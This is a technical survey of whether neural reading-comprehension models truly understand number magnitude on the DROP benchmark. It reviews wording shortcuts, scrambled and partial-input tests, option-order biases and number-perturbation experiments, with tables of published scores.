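Some questions name a number that the model must find in the passage. The painting question, as Dua and colleagues word it in full, refers to "the 12 million dollar estimation". The model can match this to "$12 million" in the passage by comparing characters. If both mentions were changed to 9 million, the minus sign would still belong in the same place. Matching is harder when the spellings differ, as with "twelve million" and "12 million". The model must then know that the two numerals are equivalent, which is part of numeracy, but it doesn't have to know whether 12 million is more or less than any other number.

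A question can be difficult even when answering it doesn't require comparing numbers. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a DROP question about how many more yards of touchdown passes Drew Brees threw than Philip Rivers. Brees threw passes of 12, 30 and 1 yards, and Rivers threw passes of 12, 12 and 14, so the answer is 43 − 38 = 5. Whether to add or subtract each number depends on who threw the pass. The paper's model credited Rivers's 14-yard pass to Brees and got 57 − 24 = 33. This is a reading error, and a better sense of the numbers' sizes would not have helped the model choose the signs.

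### Earlier systems that relied on wording

Programs for solving school arithmetic problems used words to choose operations before DROP existed. Hosseini and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization*, sorted verbs by their effect on a quantity. If Sam has 98 pennies and spends 93, the verb "spends" is enough to choose subtraction. Wang, Liu and Shi (2017), in *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*, replaced the numbers in a problem with placeholders, so their neural network chose an equation without receiving the values.

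Liu and colleagues' model for DROP comes close to answering questions without comparing numbers. It tags every number in the text, for example 53 as N9 and 24 as N10, and the network writes a short program such as diff(N9, N10). Software then looks up the tagged numbers and subtracts. The network receives the numerals along with the tags, so it could use their size, but its program refers to the numbers only by their places in the text.

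Words can signal other operations too. *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs* (2021) lists "difference" and "decline" as signs of subtraction, "longest" and "most" as signs of a maximum, and "smaller than" as a sign of a comparison. In *OPERA*, Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2022) wrote templates that assign operations to DROP questions using only the question. For example, "how many yards", followed later by "longest", indicates a maximum. Three annotators labeled 50 questions by hand, and the templates agreed with them with an average F1 of 86%.

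However, a model must choose the numbers as well as the operation. In most subtraction questions, the wording determines both. In "How many yards was the longest field goal?" the word "longest" signals a maximum but doesn't indicate which of the four distances it is. NAQANet's sign head has no maximum operation, so the network itself has to assign a plus to 53 and zeros to 33, 21 and 24. If the 24 were changed to 60, the network would have to assign the plus to 60 instead.

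Liu and colleagues' programs include a maximum operation, so their network can list the tags of all four field goals and leave the comparison to software. This program is correct for any four distances. The same question therefore requires a network to use magnitudes in NAQANet's output format but not in theirs. Their model scored 95.3 F1 on the questions for which annotators had written a maximum or minimum program, but this is no evidence that the network can compare magnitudes, because the software can do it instead.

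### Comparisons inside a subtraction or a count

Some subtraction questions require numeracy, so the claim that addition, subtraction and counting questions don't is too broad. Ran and colleagues give a counterexample from a football report in which the kicker Ryan Longwell made field goals of 26, 22 and 19 yards, in that order. The question is how many more yards his longest field goal was than his second longest. The correct answer is 26 − 22 = 4, but NAQANet+ computed 26 − 19 = 7.

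If the 19-yard kick had been 24 yards, the correct expression would have been 26 − 24. The minus sign would move from one numeral to another with no change in the wording, so answering the question requires comparing the numbers. No comparison is needed for another DROP question, which asks how many more yards Kris Brown's first field goal was than his second. Brown kicked one of 53 yards and then one of 24, so the answer is 29. The words "first" and "second" refer to the order of the kicks, so the signs stay the same for any pair of distances that fits the question.

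Ran and colleagues attribute the Longwell error to NAQANet+ being unable to recognise the 22-yard kick as the second longest. That may be right, but Longwell's kicks appear in descending order, so 26 − 19 is both the longest minus the shortest and the first minus the last. The model could have been partly right about size or ignored it altogether. The correct answer, 26 − 22, is ambiguous too, because a model could reach it by subtracting the second kick mentioned from the first. Even when a question requires magnitudes, one correct answer is weak evidence that a model represents them.

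Some counting questions also require comparing numbers. One is the DROP question about how many ethnicities have fewer than 10,000 people, to which the right answer is 3. If there were 11,595 Turks instead of 8,595, the answer would be 2. The count head therefore needs information about which populations fall below 10,000 to pick the right class.

By contrast, the number of field goals Kris Brown kicked depends on how many kicks the passage reports. Their lengths are irrelevant.

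A model might still answer the ethnicities question using only the number of digits, which is a valid but coarse measure of magnitude for whole numbers. All three groups below the threshold have four-digit populations, and 10000 has five digits, so counting the shorter numerals gives 3. A threshold of 8,000 would be a stricter test, because the model would have to exclude the 8,595 Turks and still count the 7,585 Bosniaks.

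Threshold questions also depend on accurate reference answers. Ran and colleagues print a question about how many age groups made up more than 7% of a county's population, with 5 as the answer. The accompanying passage lists four groups above 7% and one at exactly 7.0%, so a model that compared the numbers correctly would answer 4 and be marked wrong.

To answer some questions, a model needs the distance between numbers as well as their order. Zhou and colleagues give a DROP question about whether a football executive worked for the Oakland Raiders longer in 1963–1974 or in 1979–1989. The first period lasted eleven years and the second ten. If 1974 became 1972, the first period would last nine years and the answer would change, although the four dates would still be in the same order.

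### How common the exceptions are

None of these studies counts the subtraction questions in DROP that contain a comparison. The nearest figure is from Al-Negheimish and colleagues, who mention that two of their 52 questions need "nested processing", meaning one operation inside another. They don't specify whether the inner operation was a comparison. At that rate, about 34 of the 892 questions that begin "How many more" or "How many fewer" would need nested processing, but with only two cases in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred. The blanket claim is probably right for the great majority of subtraction questions.

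Estimates of how many questions are explicitly about the largest, the smallest, or the larger of two things vary with the method. Wallace and colleagues' word templates mark 7.4% of the development questions as comparative and 9.0% as superlative. In the training set, about 7.6% of the operation labels that Zhou and colleagues' templates assign are for finding the largest or smallest of several things, or the larger or smaller of two. Liu and colleagues' annotators wrote programs by hand for the development set, and 282 of its 9,536 questions, or 3%, were categorized as maximum and minimum questions.

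The 3% figure almost certainly understates the share of questions that depend on the numbers' magnitudes. Liu and colleagues' program language has no function for "less than" or "second longest", so annotators have to make those comparisons themselves, and the labels don't record them. For the Longwell question, an annotator would have to work out that 22 is the second-longest distance and enter its tag, and the program could then look like a plain subtraction. For the ethnicities question, an annotator would have to list the three small groups, and the program would be a plain count.

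Threshold questions also appear in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019), which describes a model that answers DROP questions by combining small components for finding, counting and comparing. Its examples of questions that would need new components include how many languages had fewer than 115,000 speakers and which racial groups are smaller than 2%. The paper doesn't report how many such questions there are.

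Test-set builders can look for hidden comparisons by writing out the steps of each question. *Break It Down* (2020) defines a set of such steps and applies them to more than 10,000 DROP questions. A "superlative" step returns the items with the highest or lowest number, and a "comparative" step returns the items whose number passes a comparison with a given value. In the Longwell question, the steps that find the longest and second-longest kicks come before the subtraction.

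Filtering by keywords is quicker but cruder. To collect subtraction questions from DROP, *Text Modular Networks* (2020) uses patterns such as "how many … more … than" and discards any question that contains "longest", "shortest", "highest" or "lowest", which would remove the Longwell question. It also discards questions that contain "first" or "second", so it would remove the Kris Brown question even though that question needs no comparison.

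### NAQANet's scores on comparative and superlative questions

Having set aside addition, subtraction and counting, Wallace and colleagues tested NAQANet's numeracy on the comparative and superlative questions in the development set. It scored 76.4 F1 on the comparative ones and 67.7 on the superlative ones, against 49.2 on the development set as a whole. The scores differ a good deal within each group:

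| Type | Example | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative, either-or | "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?" | 477 | 89.0 |
| Comparative, other | "Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards?" | 227 | 49.8 |
| Superlative, answer is a number | "How many yards was the shortest field goal?" | 475 | 69.2 |
| Superlative, answer is a span | "Who kicked the longest field goal?" | 380 | 66.3 |

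Wallace and colleagues conclude from these scores that NAQANet can compare two quantities and find the largest or smallest number in a list, although nobody trained it directly on magnitudes. The result surprised them and led them to look for information about number size in the model's word vectors.

The scores are well above chance, which is about 50% for a choice between two options and 25% for a choice among four field goals. But the right baseline is the score of the best rule that ignores the numbers' values, such as choosing the first option or the first field goal mentioned, rather than chance or the average over all of DROP. Wallace and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Such a rule may do well on either-or questions, since the first option is too often the right one, and later tests suggest that comparison scores are inflated.

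A question's wording also doesn't always show whether answering it requires the magnitudes of the numbers in the passage. Dua and colleagues give the example "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?", about a game in which Matt Prater kicked one field goal, of 43 yards, and John Kasay kicked three, of 39, 44 and 42 yards. The answer is Kasay whatever the distances are. Answering requires comparing how many field goals each man kicked, and neither count appears in the passage as a numeral.

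Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem with dates. Asked whether the failed attempt to assassinate Lenin or the Red Terror happened last, their model tried to compare two dates, but the answer had to come from how the text describes the events. Other passages state the ranking outright. The Skopje passage calls the Macedonians "the largest ethnic group", so a model asked for the largest group could copy the name without reading any of the population figures.

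The table below sorts the main examples by the information a model needs about the numbers. "Signs" means the output of NAQANet's sign head.

| Question | Output format | If only the numbers change | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many more people than households? | Signs | Signs stay the same | Words |
| How much more than the 12 million dollar estimate? | Signs | Signs stay the same | Words, and a match between two numerals |
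| How much longer was Brown's first field goal than his second? | Signs | Signs stay the same | Words |
| What is the difference between A and B? | Signs | Plus and minus can swap | Order |
| What is the difference between A and B? | Two numbers, with software taking the absolute difference | The pair stays the same | Words |
| How much longer was Longwell's longest field goal than his second longest? | Signs | Plus and minus can move | Order |
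| How long was the longest field goal? | Signs | The plus can move | Order |
| How long was the longest field goal? | A program with a maximum function | The program stays the same | Words |
| How many field goals did Brown kick? | Count class | The class stays the same | Words, and a count of the kicks |
| How many ethnicities had less than 10000 people? | Count class | The class can change | Order relative to 10,000 |
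| Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | Span | The span stays the same | Words, and a comparison of how many kicks each made |
| Which period was longer, 1963–1974 or 1979–1989? | Span | The answer can change even if the dates stay in order | The distances between the years |

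## Testing with scrambled questions and missing passages

NAQANet scored 89.0 F1 on either-or comparison questions, which Wallace and colleagues took as evidence of numeracy. A simple way to check such a score is to remove something the model should need and count how many answers stay correct. For example, a model that decides which of two groups is larger by comparing their sizes would have to guess if the passage giving those sizes were removed.

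Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, ran three tests in which they scrambled the questions, cut them short, or replaced the passages. They used 5,850 questions with numerical answers and 998 comparison questions from DROP's development set, identifying the comparison questions by a comparative adjective or adverb.

They tested six published models on these 6,848 questions. NAQANet, MTMSN, TASE and NumNet+ have a sign head and a count head, and NumNet+ also has a component for comparing numbers. NeRd writes a short program, and GenBERT is a BERT model with extra training on numerical data. The researchers also tested a baseline, a logistic regression on a bag of words, which records which words a text contains but not their order. All the models had trained on normal DROP questions, and only the test input changed.

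### Scrambled questions

One of the questions is how many years it took "for the population to decrease to about 1100 from 10000". The mildest shuffle cuts the question into three-word pieces and rearranges them, so "How many years" and "did it take" stay whole. Another uses two-word pieces. The harshest moves every word separately, and the question then begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population about 1100". The F1 scores were:

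| Model | Original question | 3-word pieces | 2-word pieces | Single words | Share of score kept with single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 45.7 | 41.9 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 81% |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 50.0 | 64% |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 77% |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 55.8 | 76% |
| TASE | 79.2 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 43% |
| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 57% |
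| Bag of words | 10.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 95% |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues expected scores close to random guessing. Subtracting one random number in the passage from another gets 1.8% of the questions right, and picking a random answer from the training data gets 2.5%. Even TASE scored far above both baselines.

The share of its score that a model keeps after scrambling means little without the score itself. The bag-of-words model kept 95% because it ignores word order by design, but its score was low both before and after. The encoder also seems to matter. TASE and NumNet+, which lost the most, use RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, while MTMSN, NeRd and GenBERT use BERT.

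These results are good evidence that the models make little use of word order, but much weaker evidence about how well they understand the size of numbers. "Longest", "field", "goal" and "yards" fit together in only one sensible way, so a model that fully understood number size could recover the question from the scrambled words, find the four field goals, compare their lengths and answer 53.

A correct answer to a scrambled question could even result from knowing the relative sizes of the numbers. Scrambling "How many more people are there than households?" removes the information about which number to subtract from which. A model that relies on the wording needs that information, but one that knows which number is larger can still give that number the plus sign.

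People cope with scrambled text too. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested language models on scrambled fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order, which people can often do. A model can also become sensitive to word order without learning anything about numbers. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a training method that greatly increases this sensitivity. A DROP model trained that way might do badly on scrambled questions, as it should, and still be unable to tell that 53 is more than 33.

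### Questions cut to their first words

The questions in this set have 12 words on average. Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave the models only the first two, three or five, so the population question became "How many?", "How many years?" or "How many years did it?" The F1 scores were:

| Model | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 3.8 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
| MTMSN | 6.1 | 12.0 | 22.8 |
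| NeRd | 8.7 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| GenBERT | 6.0 | 11.5 | 19.2 |
| TASE | 8.6 | 12.2 | 23.9 |
| NumNet+ | 4.3 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Bag of words | 6.3 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

With two words, four of the six models did worse than the bag of words, so lucky guesses at common answers could fully explain those scores. With five words, all six scored well above it. NAQANet kept 43% of its original score, and the others kept between 26% and 33% of theirs.

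Common answers explain part of this. The five most frequent answers are the same in the training and development sets and cover almost 20% of the data. Given two words, NeRd was right on 17.8% of the questions whose answer is among the ten most frequent, and on 4.2% of the rest. With five words, these figures rose to 30.8% and 22.2%. The smaller gap shows that NeRd was then doing more than guessing common answers.

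The models also did worse on five-word questions when the passage contained more numbers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues divided the questions into four equal groups by how many numbers the passage had. NeRd's F1 on five-word questions fell from 32.8 for passages with at most 12 numbers to 28.1, 21.6, and then 19.0 for passages with more than 23. MTMSN and TASE declined in the same way. There was no such trend on scrambled questions.

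They suggest that a model is more likely to hit the right answer when fewer expressions are possible. Twelve numbers form 66 pairs and 24 numbers form 276. Random pairs succeed 1.8% of the time, so luck alone can't account for scores near 30. But the words "How many years did it" narrow the search to years, and if the passage contains only two, there is only one pair to subtract. The model still has to assign the plus sign to one of them, which it could do by size or by their order in the passage.

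Today's language models may also answer a shortened question correctly because they memorised the test. DROP has been public since 2019. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, and the model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them. This check can give false alarms when the ending is easy to predict. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that models given 80% of the text exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from a 2026 competition, although it took place after their training. There were no such false alarms when models were given 40% to 60% of the text.

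### Missing passages

Al-Negheimish and colleagues replaced each question's passage in three ways: with a random passage from the same set, with the dummy passage "This is a sentence.", or with one fixed passage that was new to the models. These replacements would contain the evidence for the answer only by accident.

Over all 6,848 questions, the six models fell to between 8 and 17 F1, and the bag of words to between 5 and 7. NAQANet scored highest of the six with a random passage, at 16.9, though it had scored lowest with the right one.

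The comparison questions account for much of what remained. The table gives the number that each model answered correctly with the right passage, and the share of those that it still answered correctly without it:

| Model | Correct with the right passage | Kept with a random passage | Kept with the dummy | Kept with the fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
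| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2% | did not run | 58.2% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7% | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

The substitute passage, "This is a sentence.", contains no groups, players or countries, so NAQANet must have copied the roughly 606 answers it still got right from the question. Nearly all its correct comparison answers were choices between options named in the question, and it made the same choices when the passage gave it nothing to compare. This is the most damaging result in the study because this test removes the magnitudes needed for the comparison.

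The scores in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random between two options whenever the passage was missing would keep about 50% of its correct answers. MTMSN and TASE keep 56% to 63%, which is not far above that, so they could still be using the passage when they have it.

NumNet+ kept 16% to 28%, which is below the coin-toss level, so it can't usually have been choosing between the two options. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that its number-comparing component made it depend on the passage. But Ran and colleagues gave NumNet the same preference for passage spans over question spans as NAQANet+. If NumNet+ inherited this preference, it would tend to copy an irrelevant answer from the unrelated passage, whether or not it compared numbers. A low share kept is therefore weak evidence of numeracy.

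NAQANet did need the passage for questions with numerical answers. With the dummy passage, it gave about 890 exactly correct answers. Subtracting the 606 it gave to other questions leaves fewer than 300 for the 5,850 questions with numerical answers, or about 5%, and a model could get close to that by repeating a common answer. NAQANet may have needed only the words and numerals in the passage, though, and not the sizes of the numbers.

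### Why the first option is so often right

Two things could explain how NAQANet gets so many comparisons right from the question alone. General knowledge helps with some, such as a question Al-Negheimish and colleagues mention about whether households or people are the larger group. The first option is also the right one too often, a simpler cue that Ran and colleagues had tried to remove.

They trace this to how the crowd workers wrote the questions. After asking whether Germans or English were the bigger group, where the answer was Germans, a worker could write another question by changing only the wrong option, for instance to "Germans or Irish". The right answer then stays in first place through a series of questions. Workers were paid per batch of questions, so they had a reason to save effort.

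In the age-group example, NAQANet+ chose the first option for both the "larger" and the "smaller" question, even though its training data included reversed questions. A single example can't establish the rule the model followed.

These results undercut the 89.0 F1 but don't refute it. Wallace and colleagues measured that score on 477 either-or questions selected with word templates, whereas Al-Negheimish and colleagues used 998 questions and a broader filter. The two teams also used different trained copies of NAQANet, which scored 49.2 and 45.7 F1 respectively on the full development set, though some of that gap comes from stricter scoring in the later study. Nobody has reported how Wallace and colleagues' copy does on the 477 questions without their passages. Still, both sets come from the same 9,536 questions and probably overlap a great deal, so most of the 89.0 probably reflects cues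 in the questions. This argument doesn't extend to the scores on superlative questions such as "How many yards was the longest field goal?", because neither "53" nor any list of options appears in the question.

### Why DROP's own baseline missed this

Dua and colleagues had found little sign of such cues when they trained QANet with the passage's vectors set to zero. This question-only network scored 8.6 F1. It could only copy spans from the question, so it couldn't produce a count or a difference, even when the wording strongly suggested one.

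Their majority baseline was weaker still, scoring 1.4 F1. For each question word, such as "when", it always answered with the three most common spans together, a combination that almost never matches a reference answer exactly.

The question-only network also seems to have missed cues it could have used. It got 4.3% of the development questions exactly right, or about 410, while NAQANet with the dummy passage got about 606 right among the comparison questions alone.

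Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, explain why a low score on a partial-input test doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. They used SNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier that received only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the cases the classifier had missed. The extra cue depended on combining that noun with the second sentence, so a test on the second sentence alone could not detect it.

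This limitation is serious for numeracy. The rule "add the figure near 'sold' and subtract the figure near 'estimate'" needs words from both the question and the passage, so neither a question-only nor a passage-only network can learn it. A dataset could pass both tests perfectly even if a model could answer every question in it without knowing how large any number is.

A high score in a question-only test is more informative. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Kaushik and Lipton on bAbI, a collection of simple artificial reading tasks. On task 18, which tests whether one object fits inside another, a question-only model got 91%, against 93% for the best ordinary model, so success on that task is no evidence of reasoning about size. But as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, such a result shows only that a cue exists, not that the ordinary model uses it. Testing an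 already trained model on incomplete input, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues did, comes closer to showing that the model uses the cue, because its training did not force it to manage without the missing part.

### Word problems without the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, applied the same kind of test to school arithmetic. A typical problem consists of a short story and a question. For example, Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5, and Jack gave Mary 3. How many pens does Jack have now? The answer is 8 − 3, but it would be 5 + 3 if the question were about Mary, so nobody can know which calculation to do without the question.

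The best model still solved most of the test problems after researchers deleted the question from each one. Its score fell from 88.7% to 77.7% on MAWPS and from 82.2% to 64.4% on ASDiv-A, two standard collections of math word problems. Always using the most common form of equation would have scored 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A.

A model with no information about word order also scored 77.9% on MAWPS. On ASDiv-A it often relied on a single word. For example, it learned to multiply when a story contained "every", so it solved a problem about 3 letters for every one of 8 houses. When the story gave 24 letters in total and the question was how many houses there were, it still multiplied 3 by 24.

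Patel and colleagues conclude that the models rely on simple cues in the story, but their results show that the models can also use the question when the story doesn't give enough away. With the question included, the best model solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had failed without it, and 92.8% of those it had solved from the story alone.

They then wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems made by varying 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Many of the variations keep the story and change the question, so the story alone no longer determines the answer. The best model scored 43.8% on SVAMP with the questions and 30.8% without them. The score without questions was less than half the 64.4% on ASDiv-A, but it was still 70% of the full score, compared with 78% on ASDiv-A. SVAMP therefore lowered overall accuracy much more than it lowered the share of that accuracy that remained without the questions.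 Accuracy again depended on how many numbers a problem contained. The best model solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers and 25.4% of those with three.

SVAMP tests reading better than the older collections do, but it hardly tests whether a model understands magnitude. In the pens problem, the expression for Jack is the number he started with minus the number he gave away, whatever the numbers are. Patel and colleagues also left out "difference" problems because they require taking an absolute value, and these are the subtraction problems most likely to require knowing which number is larger.

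The DROP models had no way to decline a question, so answering without a passage is not in itself a fault. Language models can decline, and *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve of them would notice when 300 SVAMP stories were paired with unrelated questions. They recognised the mismatch in 56% to 99% of cases. Models do worse when the gap is less obvious. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed essential examples from language puzzles and found that models rarely declined and often still gave the correct answer.

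### Choosing a chance level and swapping the options

A score on incomplete input is meaningful only when compared with the score expected from random guessing. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often four small language models answered correctly without the passage. They got 2% to 6% on SQuAD and 36% to 61% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about 50% on BoolQ and close to nothing on SQuAD, so the higher BoolQ scores don't show that its questions are easier to answer through shortcuts.

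A model's score should be compared with that of the best rule that ignores the missing part, which is often better than random guessing. In DROP, the five most common answers cover almost 20% of the data, so the most common one must cover about 4% or more. Always giving that answer beats drawing answers at random, which scores 2.5%. For either-or questions, the comparison should be with always picking the first option, and that rule's score has to be measured on the actual questions. Testers should report comparison questions separately, since NAQANet's 14.3 F1 with the dummy passage doesn't show that it kept 95% of its correct answers to those questions.

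Swapping the order of the options removes the advantage of choosing by position. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an extreme case from a test of social bias, in which a model that always chooses the first sentence scores 1.00 in one order and 0.00 in the other. The average of 0.50 correctly shows no preference for the content of either sentence, and the gap between the scores shows that the model chooses by position.

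For comparisons it is best to swap "larger" and "smaller" as well, which turns the age-group question into four:

| Question | Right answer | If the model always picks the first option | If it always picks "under 18" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, under 18 or 18 to 24? | 18 to 24 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Which is larger, 18 to 24 or under 18? | 18 to 24 | Right | Wrong |
| Which is smaller, under 18 or 18 to 24? | Under 18 | Right | Right |
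| Which is smaller, 18 to 24 or under 18? | Under 18 | Wrong | Right |

Always choosing the first option and always choosing "under 18" each give exactly two correct answers out of four. Ran and colleagues report NAQANet+'s answers only for the order with "under 18" first, where both rules give the same answers, so their example doesn't show whether the model prefers the first position or that group. The strictest score gives credit only when all four answers are right. Neither rule ever gets that credit, while random guessing gets it one time in sixteen on average.

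Order effects persisted after the early DROP models. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, with the items in both orders and with both "longer" and "shorter" wordings. There was no passage, so the models had to recall the lengths. Of the three surface cues tested, order had the strongest effect in every model. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favored.

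*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that says yes to both must be wrong on at least one. Under a strict criterion, the rate of systematic contradictions across 4,834 pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Detecting the problem in stronger models may therefore require thousands of pairs.

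Testing all four versions of a question still doesn't detect one shortcut. A model that has learned in training that towns have more people than households will answer correctly in either order, for both "larger" and "smaller", without reading either figure. To detect this, a tester has to change the figures.

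## Testing by changing the numbers in the passage

To find out whether a model uses the numbers in a passage, a tester can change them and check whether the answer changes as it should.

The tester chooses how to change the numbers in the passage, works out the new correct answer, predicts what each kind of model would answer, and compares these predictions with the model's actual answer.

A great deal depends on the first step, as the DROP question about Ryan Longwell's field goals shows. He kicked field goals of 26, 22 and 19 yards, in that order, and the question is how many more yards his longest was than his second longest. The table shows what four possible rules return for the original kicks and for two changed versions:

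| Rule | 26, 22, 19 | 36, 32, 29 | 26, 41, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest minus second longest (correct) | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| First minus second | 4 | 4 | −15 |
| First minus last | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Longest minus shortest | 7 | 7 | 22 |

Adding 10 yards to every kick changes none of the answers, so that version tests nothing beyond the original question. Replacing the 22 with 41 makes the rules give four different answers, so the model's answer shows which of them it could be following. NAQANet's count head also can't produce the correct answer by luck, because it can only output counts up to 9.

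The first change is order-preserving, meaning that the larger of any two numbers stays larger. Adding the same amount to every number always preserves order, and so does multiplying every number by the same positive factor. The second change is order-reversing, because the second kick was shorter than the first and is now longer.

Changing the numbers in a passage without changing their order can't lower the score of a value-independent rule, because the rule returns the same signs whatever the numbers are. It also can't lower the score of a model that ranks numbers correctly at any size. The two best-known tests on DROP still use changes that are meant to treat all the numbers alike.

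### Shifting and multiplying every number

Wallace and colleagues ran the first of these tests on NAQANet. For each passage in the development set, they picked a random whole number and either added it to every number in the passage or multiplied every number by it. In two other versions, they wrote numbers as words, for example "seventy-five" for 75.

The test leaves the text of the passage alone and replaces only the vectors that the network receives for the numerals, so no new answers have to be worked out. If the numbers are multiplied by 20, the network receives the vectors for 40060 and 39940 instead of those for 2003 and 1997, but the calculator still uses 2003 and 1997. NAQANet gets the question right if it assigns a plus to 2003 and a minus to 1997.

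| Change | F1, all questions | Loss | F1, superlative questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | | 67.7 | |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 1.5 | 64.1 | 3.6 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 8.1 | 39.3 | 28.4 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 10.4 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 3.7 | 63.8 | 3.9 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 7.3 | 46.1 | 21.6 |

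Wallace and colleagues conclude that NAQANet has a strong understanding of numbers within its training range and can fail on numbers outside it.

The published results don't include a separate score for the 7,971 questions that are neither comparative nor superlative, which include most of the addition, subtraction and counting questions, but they do limit what that score could be. With factors of 11 to 100, the 9,536 questions lost an average of 10.4 points each, or about 99,200 points in total. The 861 superlative questions account for about 30,700 of those points, so the remaining 68,400 or so must come from the 704 comparative questions and the 7,971 others.

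The 7,971 non-comparative questions lost an average of between 1.8 and 8.6 points, depending on how much the comparative questions lost. The low figure assumes that the score on comparative questions fell from 76.4 to zero, and the high figure assumes that it did not change. The true loss is probably near the top of that range. About two thirds of the comparative questions are either-or questions, and NAQANet seems to answer most of those from the question alone, so changing the passage should hardly affect them. Even if the score on the remaining comparative questions fell to zero, the non-comparative questions would still have lost an average of 7.2 points.

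F1 on those questions was about 45 before the change, so it probably fell by between a sixth and a fifth. F1 on the superlative questions fell by more than half.

A rule that ignored the numbers' values would have performed just as well after the change, so NAQANet's choices do depend on the numerals. But they need not depend on the numbers' size. For example, the model may recognise 1997 as a year by its first two digits. Replacing the vector for 1997 with the vector for 39940 removes that clue, so the model may no longer find the two years it should subtract. It could make this mistake even if it had never compared 1997 with 2003.

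The superlative losses also have more than one possible explanation. NAQANet may be able to rank field goals only at the lengths that appeared in training. Or it may have learned a separate score for each numeral, such as a high one for 53 and a low one for 21. If those scores rise steadily with distance, the two explanations are nearly equivalent within the range of lengths seen in training. Adding between 1 and 20 reduced performance by only 3.6 points, which counts against the cruder explanation that the model relies on a few frequent answers such as 53, because almost any shift would have removed them.

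The versions with numbers written as words are easier to interpret because "seventy-five" has the same magnitude as 75. The loss of 21.6 points on superlative questions must therefore come from the unfamiliar spelling.

Keeping the original answers has a weakness when the question contains a number. One DROP question asks which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards. Wallace and colleagues describe changing only the numbers in the paragraph. If the 20 stays and every touchdown becomes fifty times longer, every player who scored one qualifies, but the answer key still lists only one. This could account for some of the performance loss on questions with a threshold, but not on questions about the longest or shortest field goal.

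### Four models and four changes

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, applied four fixed changes to the DROP development set and tested four models:

| Model | Original F1 | Add 10 | Add 100 | Multiply by 10 | Multiply by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 49.2 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| NumNet | 68.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
| NumNet+ | 84.4 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
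| GenBERT | 72.3 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 47.6 | 45.1 |

The 66.0 for NumNet+ is probably a misprint, because it is 10.6 points higher than the exact-match score next to it (55.4). The gap for this model is less than 4 points in every other column.

Kim and colleagues changed the text itself, unlike Wallace and colleagues. The poster for *Have You Seen That Number?* shows a 45-yard field goal changed to a 4500-yard one. They used a program that labels numbers by type, and changed only quantities, plain counts and amounts of money. They left dates, percentages, times and ordinals such as "third" unchanged, because a birth year multiplied by 100 makes no sense.

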